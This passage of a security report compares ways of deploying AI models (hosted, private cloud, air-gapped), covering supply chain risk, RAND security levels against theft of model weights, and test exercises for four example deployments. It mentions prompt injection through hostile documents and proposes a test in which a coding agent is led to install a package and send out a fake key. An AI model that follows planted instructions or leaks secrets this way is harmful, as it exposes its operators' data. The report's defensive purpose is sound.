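| Air-gapped servers | Blocks remote attack and theft over a network | Leaves insiders in place; adds people who carry files across | Weights, packages and updates still enter, in batches | Location is simple; access and record-keeping duties remain | Manual transfers and slow patches |

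The hosted model is the easiest to run, but the provider can see whatever the customer sends. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, argues for air-gapped systems partly for this reason and partly because of laws on where data may go. Both are good reasons to leave a hosted API, though a private cloud in the right country may be enough. The report also lists prompt injection as a risk of cloud models, which is less convincing. An air-gapped model can also follow instructions in a hostile document, although it has no connection through which to send data out.

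A private cloud gives the customer control over the weights but creates two groups of administrators. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to AI applications, describes an insider at either the cloud provider or the application's developer who could alter the model or read sensitive data. Confidential computing restricts the provider's administrators but does little about the developer's staff, because they choose the code that the hardware protects.

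A customer using its own servers also takes over checks that a cloud provider would otherwise make. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends using attestation to check the machine and provenance to check the files it will load. Both checks are needed because either the machine or the model can be compromised while the other is sound. Microsoft also suggests making access to weights and keys expire unless the machine keeps supplying fresh evidence of its state.

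Staffing is often the largest cost of running a model in-house. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least five employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. A small organisation usually hires an outside company for nights and weekends instead, which gives another supplier privileged access.

The NSA guidance recommends being able to return quickly to the last known good version. An organisation that stores its own weights can do this at any time, but a customer using a hosted model can do it only while the provider keeps the old version available.

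### What still crosses an air gap

An air gap removes several common risks. MLNavigator's *Offline AI Deployment Changes the Threat Model, Not the Need for Discipline* (2026), a briefing from a small research group, lists attacks on exposed services, cloud misconfiguration and most theft over a network. It also warns that insiders, physical media and unpatched flaws become greater risks. The warning is based mainly on the group's experience, but it also follows from the fact that people must carry in everything the system needs.

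Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn't Remove the Supply Chain* makes a similar argument about the files themselves. A transfer station can check a package's origin, type and malware status without identifying its components. Sonatype sells tools for this problem, but the problem is real. Model weights also have to cross the air gap, because an isolated system can't call a hosted API. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) advises agencies to treat imported models as part of the software supply chain.

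Fixes arrive only when files are transferred. If an organisation transfers files once a week, a fix released at a random time waits three and a half days on average, and seven at most. With quarterly transfers, the average wait is about six and a half weeks and the maximum is 13. MLNavigator recommends deciding in advance how long a known flaw may stay unpatched. A sensible rule would be to bring in a fix within a week if an imported document or an ordinary user could trigger the flaw, and to let fixes for flaws that can only be exploited over a remote connection wait until the next scheduled transfer.

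The organisation also needs to learn about new flaws, because a component can become urgent to replace even though nothing inside the air gap has changed. Sonatype suggests carrying in signed vulnerability data on a regular schedule and comparing it with the system's bill of materials.

Removable media that carry updates can also carry an attack. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean state-backed group that used removable media to infect air-gapped systems and pass commands and information between them. An organisation should therefore use dedicated media, inspect them on a separate machine, and control what leaves the system as strictly as what enters it.

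Some supposedly isolated networks are still indirectly connected to the internet. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) reports that spies stayed for up to ten years in networks with no direct internet access, apparently after entering through internet-facing systems. A real air gap would have blocked that route, so the organisation should look for maintenance links and shared administration machines before relying on an air gap.

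### Raising controls without closing the worst path

An organisation can improve many controls and still leave its most serious weakness open. Huang and colleagues showed this with five open-source AI projects. They scored 15 controls in each project from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongest), then recalculated the results as if every project had raised the same eight controls to 3 wherever they applied. The eight included fixed dependency versions, bills of materials, vulnerability scanning and incident response.

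Their system rates how feasible each of 54 attack techniques would be, from 0 to 3. A technique gets a 3 if any core defence against it is missing. The risk index is:

R = Σ_t F_t · I_t

Here F_t is the feasibility of technique t and I_t is its impact. The researchers set every impact to 2, so the highest possible index was 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

The index fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, which runs models on groups of servers, and from 324 to 266 for Cassava Example, a demonstration that classifies images of cassava leaves. It fell by 9% to 14% for the other three projects. But the worst technique in every project still scored 6, the maximum. The eight controls did not include API access, rate limits or abuse detection, so the techniques those would counter were as feasible as before. In KServe, 19 techniques stayed at the highest feasibility, and all of the improvement came from seven that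 were already fairly difficult.

The index measures how feasible attacks are, so a 7% fall doesn't mean 7% fewer breaches. The scoring rule also largely determines the result, because a single missing core defence keeps a technique at 3 whatever else improves. When the researchers treated every relevant control as essential, none of the projects improved. When they added two real controls, a bill of materials and automated code scanning, to copies of KServe and another project, vLLM, one of the 54 techniques became less feasible in each.

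The experiment is therefore better evidence about scoring than about attackers, but it still shows that a firm giving its managers one overall security score could report steady progress while its dominant path stays open. Such a firm should track the controls on that path separately.

### Matching defences to the attacker's capability

The expected-loss ranking matches spending to an attacker's path. RAND (2024) instead matches defences to the attacker's skill and resources in a report on preventing the theft of model weights. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, the report defines five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

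| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, least privilege, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Tracking every copy of the weights, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Approval by several people, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
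| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An organisation whose dominant threat is an insider should therefore aim for SL3, even if it expects only ordinary criminals from outside.

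The levels also cover only theft of weights worth protecting. They don't cover poisoned training data or models whose weights are already public, such as the hospital's.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements, intended to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. The draft puts the model in an air-gapped network and keeps the weights in an inner enclave with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

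Even this design depends on outside data, which under the draft people and software must screen before use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They also find current AI chips inadequate, in part because some, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, rely on the main processor for some of their protection.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task, concluding that existing technology is enough to build an SL5 data centre that only runs finished models. The design uses data diodes (hardware that lets data travel in only one direction) and requires fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. These restrictions may suit a defence agency but would rule out most commercial services.

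The right level also depends on what the organisation is protecting. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies five similar levels to the techniques behind AI models. An employee can reveal one in a short conversation, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect it. The paper's main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it.

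### Objections to matching

Many security specialists would object that an organisation needs layers of defence against every threat. The software company Red Hat recommends seven groups of controls, from the gateway that receives requests to the governance of the whole system. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. This is a sound objection to spending everything on the dominant threat, as the hardening experiment illustrates.

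The answer is to set a common minimum for all four threats and spend extra on the dominant one. A reasonable minimum would include:

- for external adversaries, regular scans of the organisation's own addresses, phishing-resistant logins and a deadline for patches
- for insiders, least privilege, prompt removal of access and logs that administrators can't change
- for supply chain compromise, lockfiles with hashes, a cooldown and a list of permitted outbound connections
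- for non-compliance, a list of duties with a named owner and evidence for each

Attackers may also respond by moving to a weaker path. Suppose the software firm halves the frequency of supply chain incidents from 0.20 to 0.10 a year, saving $0.30 million. If a share d of the attackers it stopped then succeeded through the external path, at $4 million an incident, the net saving in millions would be:

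S = 0.30 − 0.40d

The control would still save money unless more than three-quarters of those attackers got in another way. That is unlikely for most poisoned packages, because the attackers steal from whoever installs them and have no special interest in this firm. A state trying to reach one defence system will keep looking for another route, so that system needs a much higher minimum level of security on every route.

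The ranking may be wrong, especially when the top two threats are close, but confusing two close threats costs little. If the firm's external and supply chain losses were actually reversed, halving the supply chain loss would save $0.20 million a year, while the better choice would save $0.30 million. Ranking a large threat near the bottom of the list is a more expensive mistake, but the common minimum limits the damage.

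Comer and Young (2026) argue in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* that designers should first decide which losses they must prevent and use those to guide the design, instead of listing threats and adding technical controls. This is useful to do before ranking threats. An operator who decides that its chatbot must never expose every customer's records can build it without access to all of them, which reduces the possible loss from an outsider, an employee or a poisoned package.

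Expected loss also leaves out harm to other people unless the organisation counts it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* points out that a backdoor planted by a foreign adversary for use in wartime might not affect an AI company's profits in peacetime. A ranking based on the company's own losses would put that threat far too low. Developers of dangerous models should include public harm in their estimates, but competition gives them a reason not to, so this is a stronger case for regulation than for better methods of estimating loss.

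### Three conflicts between controls

A cooldown holds back the patches that stop external adversaries. RAND's first three levels call for progressively more frequent updates, so the conflict becomes sharper as security improves. The software firm could deal with it through a reviewed fast lane, which lets an update skip the three-day wait if it meets four conditions:

1. A source outside the project, such as a national cyber agency, confirms the flaw and names the fixed version. An attacker who controls the project could announce a false emergency.
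2. The flaw affects a machine that outsiders or untrusted files can reach.
3. Two people compare the new release with the old one and can explain every change.
4. The exemption covers only that file's hash, and only the machines that need it.

The firm should aim to finish this review within a day. It should also track how many updates use the fast lane. If more than about one in ten do, the conditions are probably too loose and the cooldown is giving little protection.

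A central gateway lets an organisation control its model keys, limit requests and keep one set of logs, and Red Hat calls it a critical first line of defence. But it also puts many secrets in one place, usually in software from one supplier. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, one such gateway, twice in 2026.

A workable rule is that stealing from one gateway should never give an attacker everything. Applications can log in to the gateway with short-lived tokens, so they hold no provider keys. The provider keys should have spending limits. They should also work only from the approved system and for approved actions, as Microsoft recommends for credentials in general. The organisation can run separate gateways for sensitive and ordinary applications. It should update the ordinary one several days earlier, so that a poisoned release does not reach both at once.

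Monitoring staff closely can help catch insiders, but it also creates personal data. Under GDPR, an employer that records what identifiable employees do needs a legal basis, must inform them and may collect only the data its purpose requires. A detailed log of everyone's work would be hard to justify and would be valuable to attackers.

The amount of monitoring should therefore depend on a person's access. Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five levels, with periodic checks at the lowest and intensive monitoring at the highest. For most employees, recording their actions on sensitive systems should be enough. Investigators can work with account numbers and need a second person's approval to see a name.

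Deciding how long to keep the records is harder, because slow copying like Ding's is easiest to see in a yearly total. An organisation can keep each account's daily transfer totals for a year and delete the detailed records after, say, 30 days, unless an investigation or another law requires them for longer. This preserves the evidence of slow theft without keeping a year-long record of everything people read and wrote.

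### Designs for the four examples

The software firm should use a hosted model and run its coding agents on disposable machines in a private cloud. Its largest expected loss comes from the packages those agents install. Hosting its own model would not remove any of those packages, and it would add a weights file, an inference server and model-loading scripts, all of which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count as parts of the supply chain. The firm should buy access directly from the model's provider, under a contract that requires customers' code to stay in the promised country.

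The firm should spend its extra money on a private package mirror, someone to run it, and strict limits on what the agents' machines can reach. Those limits also hinder external attackers, which matters because the firm can't be confident which of the two threats is larger.

The public chatbot should also use a hosted model, behind a small application that the operator controls. External attack is its dominant threat, and with this design the operator runs no inference server that outsiders could find. The application should limit requests, cap spending and check each user's permissions, and those checks must work even when the provider's filters fail. The operator should spend extra on patching the application and testing whether a user can reach anyone else's records.

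The hospital should keep its model on its own servers, connected only to the hospital systems it needs and an internal source of updates. This makes it easier to prove where patient notes are, which helps with non-compliance, the dominant threat. The hospital still needs a legal basis for any new use of the notes and an agreement with the company that repairs the servers. It should therefore spend more of the extra money on people who are responsible for these requirements and keep evidence of compliance than on equipment.

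Checking that a clinician is treating the patient before showing the record would help with compliance and with insiders, who may be as large a threat. If the hospital can't staff its own servers properly, a private cloud with confidential computing in an approved country is the next best choice. The encryption would limit what the cloud company's administrators could see, but the hospital would still need a contract with that company, and the encrypted notes would still be personal data.

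The defence system should stay air-gapped. External attack ranks only third there because the air gap makes it rare. The extra money should go to controls on insiders: a requirement for two people at every transfer and every visit to the machines, a hardware limit on outgoing data, and logs managed by a separate team. Supply chain compromise ranks second, so imported weights and packages should stay in a staging area until specialists have checked them. If the system faces a highly capable state, RAND's design for a secure inference data centre is a better starting point than an ordinary server room, because the software seldom needs to change.

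Confidential computing would suit a company that has to run its own secret model weights on rented machines in a physically secure data centre, but it is not the first choice for any of the four threats.

### When to rank again and what to test

Each design depends on assumptions that can stop being true. The table lists events that should prompt a new ranking and one exercise for each choice.

| Deployment | Rank the threats again when | Exercise | The design fails if |
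|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | It adopts a new agent or package source, or starts using the fast lane often | Publish a harmless package of its own, ask an agent to install it the same day, and have it try to send out a fake key | The package installs or the fake key leaves |
| Public chatbot | It gains a tool that can spend money or read more records | Testers with an ordinary account try to obtain a dummy customer's record | The application returns the record even once |
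| Hospital | It finds a new use for patient notes, changes supplier or discovers an insider incident it had missed | Choose ten patients at random and trace every copy of their notes, including backups | Staff can't locate a copy, or can't produce the legal basis and agreements that cover it |
| Defence system | It adds a transfer route or contractor, or patches start to arrive late | An authorised employee tries to take out a marked dummy file, with only a few senior staff informed | The file leaves before anyone raises an alarm |

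One successful exercise is weak evidence that a control works. Even a control that fails one time in five has about a 33% chance of passing five independent tests in a row. The organisation should repeat each exercise with a different employee, package or wording each time. A failure should also change the threat ranking. If nobody notices the dummy file, the defence agency should repair the control and raise its estimate of how often insider incidents occur.
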